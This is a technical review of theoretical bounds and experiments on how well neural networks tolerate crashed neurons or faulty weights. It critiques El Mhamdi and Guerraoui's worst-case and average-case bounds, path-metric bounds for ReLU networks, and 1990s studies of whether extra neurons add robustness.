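According to Corollary 1 of the 2017 paper, for any continuous target function, any ε' smaller than ε and any planned number of failures in each layer, there is a network whose error is at most ε' when intact and at most ε after those failures. A designer can therefore always find a network that survives a given number of failures, even if ε' is only slightly smaller than ε.

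The published proof doesn't work. It starts with a network that is accurate enough, takes its largest weights as given, and chooses layers "large enough" to satisfy Theorem 3. But enlarging the layers while keeping the same maximum weights never lowers Fep. With one hidden layer, the number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula. With several layers, extra neurons make Fep larger, because more neurons pass the error on. Enlarging the layers in the example from 100 to 200 neurons raises the limit for a crash in layer 1 from 0.625 to 2.5. The extra neurons could also change the function the network computes, and the proof gives no way to prevent this.

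The corollary is nevertheless true, and replication with rescaled weights proves it. Make m copies of every hidden neuron and divide all the outgoing weights by m. The network still computes the same function, so its intact error is still at most ε'. Each layer now has m times as many neurons, and each weight after the first hidden layer is 1/m of its former size, so the products of layer size and weight stay the same. The formula contains one more weight than it has layer sizes, however, because the path from a failed neuron to the output crosses one more set of connections than intermediate layers. That leaves a factor of 1/m:

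Fep ≤ (C/m) · Σ_{l=1…L} [ f_l · K^(L−l) · w_m^(L+1) · Π_{j=l+1…L} N_j · w_m^(j) ]

Here N_j and the weights are those of the original network, so everything after C/m is fixed. A large enough m brings Fep below any positive margin. The same argument works for Byzantine neurons with limited signals if C + 1 replaces C.

In the three-layer example, a margin of 0.06 requires 0.625/m ≤ 0.06, so the network needs at least 11 copies of each neuron. It then has 3,300 neurons instead of 300 and is guaranteed to tolerate the loss of any one of them. To be guaranteed to tolerate one crash in every layer, it needs 17 copies of each neuron, or 5,100 neurons.

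El Mhamdi and Guerraoui present the corollary as showing that robust networks can be arbitrarily close to ones that aren't robust, since the difference between ε' and ε can be as small as the designer likes. With this construction, halving the margin roughly doubles the number of neurons required, so a very small margin is possible in principle but takes a very large number of neurons. If the number of failures grows in proportion to the number of neurons, as it would with a fixed rate of defects on a chip, replication gives no benefit under this bound, because with m times as many failures in each layer, Fep returns exactly to its original value.

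### Bounds for modern networks

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui designed Fep for fully connected layers whose neurons have bounded outputs. El Mhamdi and colleagues later extended the formula to ReLU networks by giving each layer its own constant, the largest output of any neuron in that layer. Since K is 1 for ReLU, the factor per layer in the three-layer example rises from 2.5 to 10.

The 2017 paper also sketches an extension to convolutional networks, which process images. Each neuron in these networks receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Many connections share the same weight, so w_m is the maximum of a short list. A failed neuron affects only the neurons whose patches include it, so counting only those neurons, instead of all N_j, would often lower the limit a great deal.

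ReLU networks cause another difficulty. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 can greatly change the bound, even though the network computes the same function and a crash of that neuron does the same damage. Suppose a single layer has 100 ReLU neurons with outputs of up to 1 and outgoing weights of 0.01. Rescaling one of them this way raises its maximum output to 100 and lowers its outgoing weight to 0.0001. The largest output in the layer is now 100, while the largest weight is still 0.01, so the bound for one crash rises from 0.01 to 1.

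Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, avoid this problem by following complete paths through the network. A path runs along connections from an input, or from a neuron's bias, to an output. Its value is the product of all the weights on it, and rescaling a neuron leaves that product the same because the factors of 100 cancel. When a neuron crashes, the network loses every path through that neuron, and

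change in output ≤ max(1, largest input) · (sum of the absolute values of the lost paths)

"Largest input" means the largest absolute value among the numbers fed into the network. If the network has several outputs, the bound limits the sum of the changes in all of them.

The bound can be derived by fixing an input. Each ReLU neuron is then either on, and passes its total along unchanged, or off, and blocks every path through it. The output is the sum of the unblocked paths, each multiplied by the input where it starts. If no other neuron switched on or off, deleting paths would change the output by at most their total size. But crashes can cause other neurons to switch, so Gonon and colleagues shrink the deleted weights to zero gradually. The simple argument applies between switches, and they show that the changes add up to no more than the stated limit.

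This bound covers networks with pooling (combining neighbouring values) and shortcuts between layers, so it applies to many standard image networks, including ResNet and VGG. It gives no guarantee for transformers because it doesn't cover attention.

Gonon and colleagues use the bound for pruning, removing the weights with the smallest path sums. To bound the damage from any k crashes, one can instead add up the k largest path sums of individual neurons. This counts a path twice if it runs through two of the crashed neurons, which makes the bound higher than necessary but never too low. Like Theorem 1, it covers every set of k neurons without checking each set, and it uses each neuron's actual connections instead of assuming the largest weight everywhere.

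The number of paths is enormous, but a modified run of the network adds them up without listing them. Computing the path sums of all 12 million weights in ResNet18 took 32 milliseconds. A neuron's path sum is the total of the path sums of its outgoing weights.

The result may still be far too pessimistic. Gonon and colleagues prove that for every architecture the limit is exact for some weights and some input, but as with Theorem 1, a particular trained network may be far from that case. Taking absolute values removes cancellation between paths, and the sum includes paths that inactive neurons would block. In their experiment, pruning by path sums gave the same accuracy as removing the smallest weights, for cuts from 10% to 80%. They retrained the networks after pruning, so the experiment tests the ranking of weights, not how close the limit is to the damage from a crash.

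The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues use can give much tighter limits than the path bound, because they account for the signs of the weights and for which neurons can be active. However, they handle only one set of crashed neurons and a small region of inputs at a time. The path bound covers all sets of k neurons and all inputs up to a given size, but its limit may be too high to be useful.

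## Estimates for random failures

A guarantee against the worst set of crashes covers cases that may almost never happen. If neurons fail at random, the designer mostly needs to know the usual size of the error and how often it will exceed the limit. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault estimated the usual error in their 2017 paper on average tolerance, and the 2019 theory of probabilistic tolerance addresses how often the error exceeds the limit.

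### Replacing the largest weight with the average

The worst-case theorem for one hidden layer assumes that every crashed neuron has the largest weight. If the crashed neurons are a random sample, their expected weight is the layer's average. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore keep the proof but replace w_m with w_av, the mean absolute value of the output weights. The network tolerates N_fail crashes on average if

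N_fail ≤ (ε − ε') / (C·w_av)

Here C is the largest output of any neuron, and ε and ε' refer to the error averaged over inputs.

The previous section's network has one output weight of 0.05, another 99 of 0.001 and a margin of 0.06. The two worst-case bounds guaranteed that it tolerates 1 and 11 crashes. Its average weight is 0.00149, so it tolerates 40 random crashes on average. But on an input where every neuron outputs 1, there is a 40% chance that the 40 crashes include the neuron with the large weight, and the output then changes by 0.089, which exceeds the margin. In the other 60% of cases it changes by 0.040, so the mean change is just under 0.06.

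The formula also leaves out cancellation. In network C, where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the average weight is 5.01, so the estimate for k crashes is 5.01·k. But random crashes remove both positive and negative contributions, and their effects partly offset each other, so the real change grows roughly with the square root of k.

For deeper networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues put average weights into the Fep formula and call the result Erf_av. They claim in their second theorem that the average change in the output is at most Erf_av, but this is false for some networks. The formula is correct for a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each, in which every first-layer neuron outputs 1 and all later weights are 0.01. The output is 1, and the crash of one first-layer neuron lowers it by 0.01, which equals Erf_av.

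If everything instead passes through a single second-layer neuron, with incoming weights of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other 99 have only zero weights, the output is still 1 and a first-layer crash still lowers it by 0.01. But the average weight into the second layer is now 0.0001 and the average output weight is 0.01, so the formula gives 0.01 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.0001, which is 100 times too small. Multiplying the averages ignores the fact that the large incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron. The single-layer theorem is sound, but Erf_av is only an estimate for deeper networks.

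El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019), in *Fatal Brain Damage*, give a bound without this flaw. If each input to a network fails with probability p, and no activation function magnifies changes, then

average size of the change ≤ p·|W_L|·…·|W_1|·|x|

where |W_l| is the table of absolute weights into layer l and |x| lists the absolute inputs. Multiplying whole tables keeps track of which weights meet at which neuron. The same bound covers crashes in a hidden layer if one treats that layer's outputs as the inputs to the rest of the network. With p = 1%, it gives 0.01 for both versions of the example.

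### Tests on random networks and handwritten digits

El Mhamdi and colleagues first tested their formula on networks with four layers of four neurons, which were small enough that they could try every combination of crashed neurons. They drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. When they made the ReLU activation functions K times steeper, the error grew as K⁴, which they count as confirmation. However, in a ReLU network without biases, this change multiplies the output by K⁴ whether or not neurons have crashed. The difference between the intact and damaged outputs must therefore grow as K⁴, so the result is little evidence that the estimate is accurate.

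With sigmoids, the error grew as K⁴ only when K was far below 1, and then levelled off because sigmoid outputs cannot exceed 1. The researchers also compared the largest error over all inputs and all sets of crashes with the largest error for each input, averaged over inputs. With ReLU, the first measure was about 100 times the second, so unusual inputs accounted for much of the worst-case error. With sigmoids, the two measures were close.

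El Mhamdi and colleagues then tested networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Some had three layers of eight ReLU neurons. Others had the single layer of 48 neurons mentioned earlier and were trained with dropout rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30%. The estimate stayed above the measured error, and the gap was wider for networks trained with more dropout. They show this in graphs but give no figure for the typical gap. One graph compares Erf_av with the error from the worst set of crashes for each image, averaged over images. The theorem doesn't guarantee a limit on that error, so the estimate was higher for these networks than it had to be.

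They suggest using the estimate to choose between networks without seeing the data. If the average error must not exceed 0.15, the estimate allows three crashes in each of the networks trained with dropout, but not in the one trained without it. With a limit of 0.03, it allows one crash in the networks with 20% and 30% dropout and none in the others. They conclude that the network without dropout "cannot tolerate 3 crashes", but an upper estimate cannot show this, because the real error may be lower. The conclusion is reasonable only if the estimate is known to be close to the real error.

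### The mean and spread of independent crashes

An average error doesn't tell the designer how often the error will exceed the limit. For that, one also needs to know how much the error varies. Suppose that each neuron in a single layer crashes independently with probability p, and let s_i = w_i·y_i(X) be the contribution of neuron i. The change in the output, Δ, then has

mean = −p·(s_1 + … + s_n) = −p·F_neu(X)

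variance = p·(1 − p)·(s_1² + … + s_n²)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of a deviation. Because the crashes are independent, the variance is the sum of p(1 − p)·s_i² over all neurons.

Networks A, B and C from earlier sections all have 100 neurons and output 1. With p = 1%, the formulas give:

| Network | Mean change | Standard deviation |
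|---|---|---|
| A: work shared equally | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| B: one neuron does everything | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| C: large contributions that cancel | −0.01 | 4.98 |

The means are again identical, and only the standard deviation shows which network is safe.

In a wider version of A with n neurons, each neuron contributes 1/n. The squares of these contributions add up to 1/n, so the variance of the change is p(1 − p)/n. The mean change is −p at any width. Chebyshev's inequality gives a guaranteed bound from the mean and variance. The chance that a quantity lies at least t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². The mean drop here is 0.01, so a drop of more than 0.05 is more than 0.04 from the mean.

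| Neurons | Mean change | Standard deviation | Chebyshev's limit on the chance of a drop above 0.05 | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | −0.01 | 0.001 | 0.06% | below 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

Chebyshev's inequality gives such a loose bound because it holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance. In a network as simple as A, one can calculate the chance directly from the number of crashes, but in a deeper network only the mean and variance may be available.

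Extra width doesn't help if the mean change exceeds the limit. If the largest acceptable drop were 0.005, the network with 100 neurons would stay within it only when no neuron crashed, which happens 37% of the time. The network with 10,000 neurons would almost always exceed the limit, because its drop is usually close to 0.01. A designer who knows p can remove the mean change by multiplying every neuron's output by 1/(1 − p), as El Mhamdi and colleagues point out. If the estimate of p is wrong, some mean change remains.

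Unlike the worst-case bound, these formulas show a benefit from replication even when the number of failures grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Replacing every neuron with m copies divides the variance by m, although m times as many neurons crash on average. With 50,100 neurons, enough to reduce every contribution to 0.01, network C still has a standard deviation of 0.22.

### Extending the calculation to deep networks

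Testing every pattern of crashes in a deep network is impractical, so *Fatal Brain Damage* offers two shortcuts. If crashes are so rare that two seldom happen together, it is enough to crash each neuron alone and record the change in the output, d_i:

mean ≈ p·(d_1 + … + d_n), variance ≈ p·(d_1² + … + d_n²)

Measuring d_i, the change in the network's output when neuron i crashes, takes one run of the network per neuron. A faster method estimates d_i from the slope g_i, the rate at which the network's output changes with the output of neuron i. A crash changes that neuron's output from y_i to 0, so d_i ≈ −y_i·g_i. Software for training networks can compute all the slopes in a single backward pass, however many crashes there are to try.

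The single-crash formula is reliable only if the expected number of crashes, n·p, is below about 1. With 10,000 neurons and p = 1%, about 100 neurons crash at once, and the formula leaves out interactions between them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues handle this case by assuming that neighbouring neurons in a wide layer compute similar functions. They treat a layer's neurons as points on a line from 0 to 1, with weights that follow a mostly smooth function of position. A wider layer samples the same function at more points, and each weight shrinks as 1/n so that the totals stay the same. They call this the continuous limit.

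Under this assumption, one neuron affects the output by an amount proportional to 1/n, and the interaction between two neurons is proportional to 1/n². The expected number of crashed pairs is about n²p²/2, so all the interactions together come to roughly p², however wide the layer is. Theorem 1 makes this precise for crashes in one layer:

mean of Δ = −p·Σ y_i·g_i + R₁, with R₁ of order D₂·(p + 1/n)² at most

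variance of Δ = p·Σ (y_i·g_i)² + R₂, with R₂ of order D²·(p + 1/n)³ at most

R₁ and R₂ are the errors of the approximation. D₂ limits the curvature of the function that leads from the layer to the output, and D limits both its slope and its curvature. The theorem and the guarantee that follows from it rest on these assumptions:

- Neurons crash independently, each with the same probability p within a layer, and p is at most about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.
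- Every layer has at least about 100 neurons.
- As the layers widen, the network approaches one fixed continuous network, and D₂ and D don't grow with the width.
- The activation function is smooth, and its slope is at most 1 after any necessary rescaling of the weights.

If neurons crash in several layers, the layers' means and variances add up, as long as p is small in every layer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to get the final guarantee. They add a small allowance for the chance that the crashes remove an unusually large share of a layer's weights, since the approximation holds only when the damage is small.

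The sum in the variance has n terms of order 1/n², so the main term falls as p/n, as in the averaging network. The mean is a sum of n terms of order 1/n and generally doesn't shrink with width. But the theorem doesn't prove that the whole variance falls as 1/n, because R₂ may contain a term of order p³, which stays the same as n grows. The main term is clearly larger than the possible error only if n is well above 1/√p and well below 1/p². For p = 0.001, these limits are about 30 and a million neurons. For p = 0.01, they are 10 and 10,000, so the larger averaging network is at the edge of the range. The formulas are still accurate for that network, because a plain average has no curvature. The researchers expected that a smaller R₂ was possible but could not prove it.

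The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the variance under the slightly stronger assumption that crashing any one neuron changes the output by at most c/n, whichever others have already crashed. The variance is then at most p(1 − p)·c²/n for every value of p, even for ReLU. It therefore shrinks with width whenever each neuron's influence is this small, and smoothness matters mainly for predicting the mean and the exact variance.

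### Do trained networks meet the assumption?

A network made by replication approaches a continuous limit exactly, because the copies of a neuron are identical neighbours, but an untrained network with standard random weights does not. Designers usually choose the starting weights so that the output has a typical size of about 1 at any width. Since contributions with random signs partly cancel, each of the n contributions must then be about 1/√n. If 1% of the neurons crash, a network of 100 neurons loses one contribution of about 0.1, which changes the output by about 0.1. A network of 10,000 neurons loses 100 contributions of about 0.01, and the typical change is √100 × 0.01, which is also 0.1, so the extra width gives no protection. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that their theory excludes networks so wide that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values.

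To see what ordinary training does, they trained sigmoid networks on MNIST with a first hidden layer of 50 to a few thousand neurons and a second of 100. If the continuous limit holds, the slopes should fall as 1/n and the curvatures as 1/n². Both fell more slowly, too slowly for Theorem 1 to apply. Adding a penalty for differences between neighbouring neurons produced the predicted rates but reduced accuracy from 98% to 90%. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, were much the same. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, ordinary training was enough to produce the predicted rates.

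The theorem's conditions are sufficient for tolerance but not necessary. In one demonstration, the researchers used an automatic procedure to produce a network with a guarantee. The starting network already met the required failure rate in tests, but it wasn't smooth enough for the proof. Making it smoother raised the failure rate, which fell again only after the procedure added neurons.

*Fatal Brain Damage* also shows that, to a first approximation, rare random crashes don't change the average loss (the measure of error that training minimises) of any smooth network whose training has fully converged. On average, crashes in a layer have nearly the same effect as multiplying all the weights that lead out of it by 1 − p, and at convergence small changes to the weights no longer change the average loss. El Mhamdi and colleagues think this partly explains why trained networks tolerate faults.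 In sigmoid networks trained on the Boston data, the predicted change did shrink as training went on.

This is a weak form of tolerance, because network B has it too. If the target is 1, both A and B are perfectly trained. Yet with p = 1%, crashes give A an average squared error of 0.0002 and B an error of 0.01, 50 times as large. The approximation covers only small changes in the output, and the one crash that matters in B causes a large change.

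### How well the formulas predict the damage

On sigmoid networks of about 50 neurons trained on the Boston data, El Mhamdi and colleagues compared four estimates with the error they measured in simulated crashes. Only the single-crash and slope formulas gave meaningful predictions. The estimates based on matrix norms or absolute weights did not even rank the networks usefully. The single-crash formula was always more accurate than the slope formula, as expected, since it takes more computation. Random ReLU networks of about 20 neurons gave similar results. With p = 0.001 and 50 neurons, the expected number of crashes is only 0.05, so this was an easy test for a formula that neglects simultaneous crashes.

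In a more demanding test on MNIST, the researchers trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons at ten dropout rates from 0 to 6%, then crashed each neuron with a probability of 5%, or about five neurons at a time. Networks trained with more dropout withstood the crashes better. The single-crash and slope formulas ranked the networks by dropout rate with only 4% of pairs in the wrong order, while the norms of the weights and the other bounds failed to rank them. The formulas can therefore help compare networks even when p is too high for them to predict the error precisely.

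In a separate check on a random four-layer network, the errors from crashes in different groups of layers added up to within a few per cent of the error when all those layers had crashes.

The largest networks they examined were VGG16, VGG19 and MobileNet, three standard image classifiers, with p = 1% in every layer. They report logarithms, and these figures assume natural logarithms, which fit the known sizes of the networks:

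| Network | Layers | Parameters | Parameters per layer | Standard deviation of the output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 23 | 130 million | 6 million | 0.00009 |
| VGG19 | 26 | 150 million | 5 million | 0.0001 |
| MobileNet | 93 | 4 million | 44,000 | 0.01 |

The variance of MobileNet's error is about 120 times that of VGG16's, which fits the idea that wide layers protect a network. But the comparison uses a single image, and the networks differ in depth and design as well as width. The standard versions also output probabilities, which change little when one class already has a probability near 1, so VGG16's variance may be lower because its prediction for this image was more confident. The comparison doesn't test the formula's accuracy, because it gives only one variance for each network and no separate measurement to check it against.

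### Where the estimates fail

The variance falls this fast with width only if neurons crash independently. Suppose that the 10,000 neurons of the averaging network sit in blocks of 100, and that each block shares a component whose failure disables the whole block. If each component fails with a probability of 1%, every neuron still has a 1% chance of failing. But the network now behaves like one with 100 neurons, so its standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.001, and Chebyshev's limit rises from 0.06% to 6%. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of neurons prevents the standard deviation from falling below 0.01, however many neurons the designer adds.

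When one neuron dominates the output, the slope formula can completely miss the damage from losing it. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe an output of the form (y_1 − α)², in which only neuron 1 matters. If α is 0.5 and neuron 1 outputs 0.5, the slope is zero and the formula predicts that crashes have no effect, but a crash of neuron 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.25, whatever the network's width. The single-crash formula would detect this because it uses the output computed with the neuron crashed. Trained networks can contain dominant neurons, such as the one or two that accounted for much of the true-or-false verdict in the language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested.

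Both formulas can be wrong for ReLU neurons, because the slope of a ReLU changes abruptly at zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 0.999 minus the average of 10,000 neurons that all output 1. Its input is −0.001, so it outputs 0. One crash raises the input to −0.0009 and the output stays at 0, so both formulas predict no change. But with p = 1%, about 100 neurons crash, and the neuron outputs about 0.009. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that only a small percentage of ReLU neurons are close to zero on any given input, so the approximation works for most of them.

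The formulas assume that damage grows in proportion to p, which is inaccurate when p is high. For example, if every neuron in a wide ten-layer network outputs the average of the previous layer and the signal starts at 1, the output without failures is also 1. If each neuron crashes with probability p, every layer multiplies the signal by about 1 − p, so the output is about (1 − p)¹⁰. The formulas give a drop of 10·p. For p = 1%, this is 0.10, close to the true 0.096. For p = 20%, it is 2, which is more than the whole output, while the true drop is 0.89. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that some functions curve so sharply that losing even the expected share of neurons does too much damage. For a fixed p, no number of extra neurons makes a network that computes such a function reliable.

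## What experiments on small networks found

In the early 1990s, several groups trained small networks of different sizes, damaged them and measured how much worse they performed. Most found that adding neurons gave little or no protection under ordinary training. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui write that experiments have shown over-provisioning to make networks robust, but one of the four works they cite in support found little or no such benefit under ordinary training.

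### An advantage that few had tested

Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and Improving the Fault-Tolerance of Multilayer Perceptrons in a Pattern-Recognition Application*, write that researchers had rarely studied fault tolerance, though it was often cited as an advantage of neural networks. Minai and Williams (1994), in *Perturbation Response in Feedforward Networks*, make a similar complaint about robustness in general. Lin and Wu (1994) saw very little evidence that general learning algorithms produce networks that keep working when damaged.

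In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* (1994), Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka describe two reasons for the belief that neural networks tolerate the loss of neurons. The first is that a network with so many neurons must contain some redundancy. The second is an analogy with human memory, which survives the steady death of brain cells. They compare such a memory to a hologram, where losing a small piece slightly blurs the whole picture instead of deleting one part of it. Neither argument shows that training spreads the work across a network in this way. Mehrotra and colleagues object that redundancy in some parts of a system does not protect it when other parts fail.

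A report written for the US Air Force describes well-known networks that a single failure could ruin. One came from Rumelhart and colleagues, who popularised backpropagation, the standard training method. Their network tests whether a string of six ones and zeros reads the same in both directions, using two hidden neurons with opposite weights. A symmetric string leaves both neurons off. Any other string switches on exactly one of them, which suppresses the answer "symmetric". If either neuron crashes, the network misclassifies 28 of the 56 asymmetric strings as symmetric.

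That network has no spare neurons, so its fragility is unsurprising. But Mehrotra and colleagues report that a single failure was still catastrophic in larger networks trained on the same task in the usual way.

### The studies cited for a benefit

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effect of size on an easy task. The input is a point in a square, and the network has to name the quarter of the square that contains it. Two hidden neurons are enough, because one can separate left from right and the other top from bottom. The researchers trained networks with two or more hidden neurons on 1,000 points and then changed individual weights by various percentages of their value. (A change of −100% sets a weight to zero.)

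The average error after a fault fell when the researchers increased the number of hidden neurons from two to three, and again from three to four, but it hardly improved beyond four. The error after the most damaging fault didn't fall at all. They concluded that the average had improved only because it included more weights that didn't matter, and they called the extra neurons "completely and uselessly redundant".

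Counting the weights shows how such an average can fall. Each hidden neuron in these networks has two incoming weights, a bias and four outgoing weights, and the output neurons have four biases, which makes 7h + 4 weights for h hidden neurons. Suppose that two neurons do all the work and that faults in the others have no effect. Relative to the smallest network, the damage from one fault is then:

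| Hidden neurons | Weights | Average damage | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25 | 72% | 100% |
| 4 | 32 | 56% | 100% |
| 6 | 46 | 39% | 100% |

These percentages are calculated from the assumption, not measured, but they show the same pattern, in which the average improves by smaller and smaller amounts and the worst case does not improve.

Whether the lower average matters in practice depends on how many faults occur. If exactly one weight fails, a network with extra, useless weights is safer, because the fault will often hit one of them. If every weight has the same small chance of failing, the network with four hidden neurons has 32 faults for every 18 in the smallest network, and the expected damage is the same in both.

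In another experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden neurons to identify three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. They forced the output of each hidden neuron in turn to a range of values and recorded how much the error rose. The most sensitive neuron accounted for 26% of the total rise and the five least sensitive together for 9%, whereas each neuron would have accounted for 10% if all had contributed equally. Ordinary training had therefore produced a network between the two extremes described earlier, in which all neurons contribute equally or one neuron does everything.

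The researchers then rebuilt the iris network by deleting its least important neurons and adding copies of the most important ones. The original network, with ten hidden neurons, was about as robust to large changes in the weights as a rebuilt network with six, and it was less robust to small changes than any other network in the comparison. The report therefore contains evidence that extra neurons can protect a network, but only when the designer decides what those neurons do.

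The other three works add little support for El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's statement. The three researchers behind the Air Force report wrote *Robustness of feedforward neural networks* (Chiu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 1993) with one co-author, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent evidence. Haykin's *Neural Networks and Learning Machines* is a general textbook, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui cite without a page number.

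Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993), in *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons*, came closest to the question by studying the destruction of whole neurons. They found that ordinary backpropagation doesn't lead to the best possible robustness, and that a modified training algorithm improves it. Kerlirzin and Réfrégier (1995), in *Theoretical investigation of the robustness of multilayer perceptrons*, then developed a theory for networks with one hidden layer and no activation functions. They showed that robustness can improve greatly without any loss of performance in normal use.

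Kerlirzin's results suggest that networks could have been more tolerant of losing neurons than backpropagation made them, as one would expect when training measures the error only with every neuron working. They don't show that adding neurons to an ordinarily trained network makes it more robust.

### A sine wave and a single lost weight

Segee and Carter, in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* (1991), compared pairs of networks that started with the same neurons and the same random weights. Each network had one input, one output and one to three hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, with 150 to 250 weights in total. They trained the networks to output the sine of the input, using 50 evenly spaced points from −π to π.

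The researchers trained one of the twin networks normally, for 30,000 passes through the training set. They trained the other in the same way, but after every 500 passes they removed the neuron whose loss they estimated would raise the error least. They then set each remaining weight in both networks to zero, one at a time, and recorded the rise in the root mean square error.

In the pair they describe in detail, the normal network had 180 weights and the pruned one 62. The larger network was no more tolerant. It contained several weights whose loss, one at a time, raised the error by at least 0.707. That is the root mean square value of the sine wave itself, and hence the error of a network that always outputs zero. Losing one weight out of 180 could therefore make the network no better than having no network at all. The largest rises in the pruned network were slightly higher, but Segee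 and Carter did not consider the difference significant. (A misprint drops a "not" from the first sentence of their conclusion and reverses its meaning, as the next sentence and the abstract make clear.)

Removing one weight can cause an error larger than the function itself, because the network builds the function from steps that partly cancel. A sigmoid neuron contributes a step, which is close to zero on one side and close to its full outgoing weight on the other. The sine wave falls from 0 to −1, rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the network needs both upward and downward steps. Suppose one neuron supplies the rise in the middle by contributing 0 to the left half of the curve and 2 to the right half. Without it, the output is 2 too low for half of the inputs, and the root mean square change is √(½ × 2²), or about 1.41. Network C was a more extreme case, in which every neuron's contribution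 was larger than the output.

The surviving weights of the pruned network matched weights of similar size in its twin almost one to one. Pruning had mainly removed the small weights, and none below about 0.3 in magnitude remained. Segee and Carter infer that the random starting weights determine which neurons will matter, an idea close to the much later lottery ticket hypothesis. If they are right, adding neurons increases the number that could become important but doesn't make training spread the computation across them.

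Segee and Carter removed weights rather than neurons. This makes little difference to the conclusion for a network with one hidden layer and one output, because setting a neuron's only outgoing weight to zero is the same as crashing the neuron. In their deeper networks, a crash would remove all of a neuron's outgoing weights at once, and they did not measure the effect of this.

The small network was made by pruning a large one, so the comparison shows that the removed neurons had offered no protection against the worst single faults. It does not show whether a network trained at the smaller size would be equally tolerant. The larger network still has an advantage against random faults. If both networks have the same number of critical weights, a single random fault is about three times as likely to hit one in the pruned network, because it has fewer weights in total.

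### Extra neurons as a liability

Emmerson and Damper trained networks with various numbers of hidden neurons on a pattern-recognition task, then damaged them. Contrary to their hypothesis, networks with more hidden neurons were not significantly more fault tolerant, and excess hidden neurons even appeared to be a disadvantage.

Experiments on small networks found that having a hidden layer made them more tolerant of faults. A single-layer perceptron, which connects its inputs directly to its outputs, was considerably less tolerant than any of the networks with hidden neurons, including one with fewer adjustable weights, so the number of weights can't explain the result. This may be because a hidden neuron's activation function limits how much of a disturbance it passes on, whereas a fault in a single-layer perceptron directly changes the output neuron's total input.

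Emmerson and Damper had argued in an earlier paper, *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons* (1992), that tolerance must depend on the representations a network acquires in training and on how it distributes them over its neurons. They examined these representations with singular value decomposition, which breaks the joint activity of many neurons into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. Two neurons whose activity always rises and falls together produce only one pattern, so either could partly stand in for the other. If every neuron adds a strong pattern of its own, none has a backup, however many there are. The analysis supported their experimental results.

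A simple technique called augmentation could turn excess neurons into protection against the loss of neurons. Phatak and Koren later calculated how much copying of hidden neurons is needed for complete protection.

One possible reason extra neurons make a network less robust is that each is another part that can fail in a harmful way. If an idle neuron normally outputs 0 and has an outgoing weight of 0.5, a crash has no effect, but getting stuck at 1 adds 0.5 to the next neuron's input. In *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, Clay and Sequin (1991) warn that a failed hidden neuron can do much more damage than one whose output goes to zero.

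### Why the findings seem to disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's summary of the literature. Mehrotra and colleagues, Segee and Carter, and Emmerson and Damper all found that larger networks, trained in the ordinary way, were not reliably more tolerant of damage. The experiments do differ on how much size matters and under what conditions, but the differences are hard to settle because hardly any two groups ran the same experiment.

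| Study | Task | Damage | Effect of extra neurons under ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segee and Carter | Approximating a sine wave | Single weights set to zero | No more tolerance than in the pruned twin |
| Emmerson and Damper | Pattern recognition | Various amounts of damage | No significant gain, possibly a loss |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Naming the quarter of a square | Single weights changed by a percentage | Lower average error, same worst case |

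The type of fault tested determines which parts of a network look important. When the experimenter changes weights by a percentage of their value or sets them to zero, faults in large weights tend to do more damage than faults in small ones. A neuron stuck at 1 does the most damage when its correct output is near 0, which is when a crash does the least. A network can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another.

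Robustness also depends on the task. On the sine wave, every change in the output counts as error, but a classifier's output can change somewhat before its answer flips. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recorded the share of wrong answers as well as the squared error. They also found that the sensitive weights are in different places for different tasks. In networks of minimal size with many more inputs than outputs, faults between the hidden layer and the output did less harm than faults between the input and the hidden layer. The reverse was true in those with many more outputs than inputs.

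Very easy tasks may also make extra neurons seem more useless than they are. Once two neurons have learned to divide the square into quarters, the error is close to zero, so there is little left for a third neuron to improve. On a harder task, a third neuron could still reduce the error, so the network would learn to use it, though not necessarily as a backup for the others.

Training seems to matter most, since several groups independently reached this conclusion. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* concludes from a character-recognition example that fault tolerance doesn't arise without a suitable learning scheme. To provide fault tolerance, Lin and Wu simulated occasional neuron failures during training. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* shows that networks with identical functions can differ significantly in reliability when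 hardware faults corrupt their stored weights, as networks A and B do when neurons crash.

Piuri later simulated networks with different numbers and arrangements of neurons, all built for the same categories of input. Even single errors had a considerable effect on the output. Retraining the damaged networks reduced the error, but what remained was generally too large to ignore. He concluded that designers can't treat neural networks as intrinsically fault tolerant.

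### What small networks can show about larger ones

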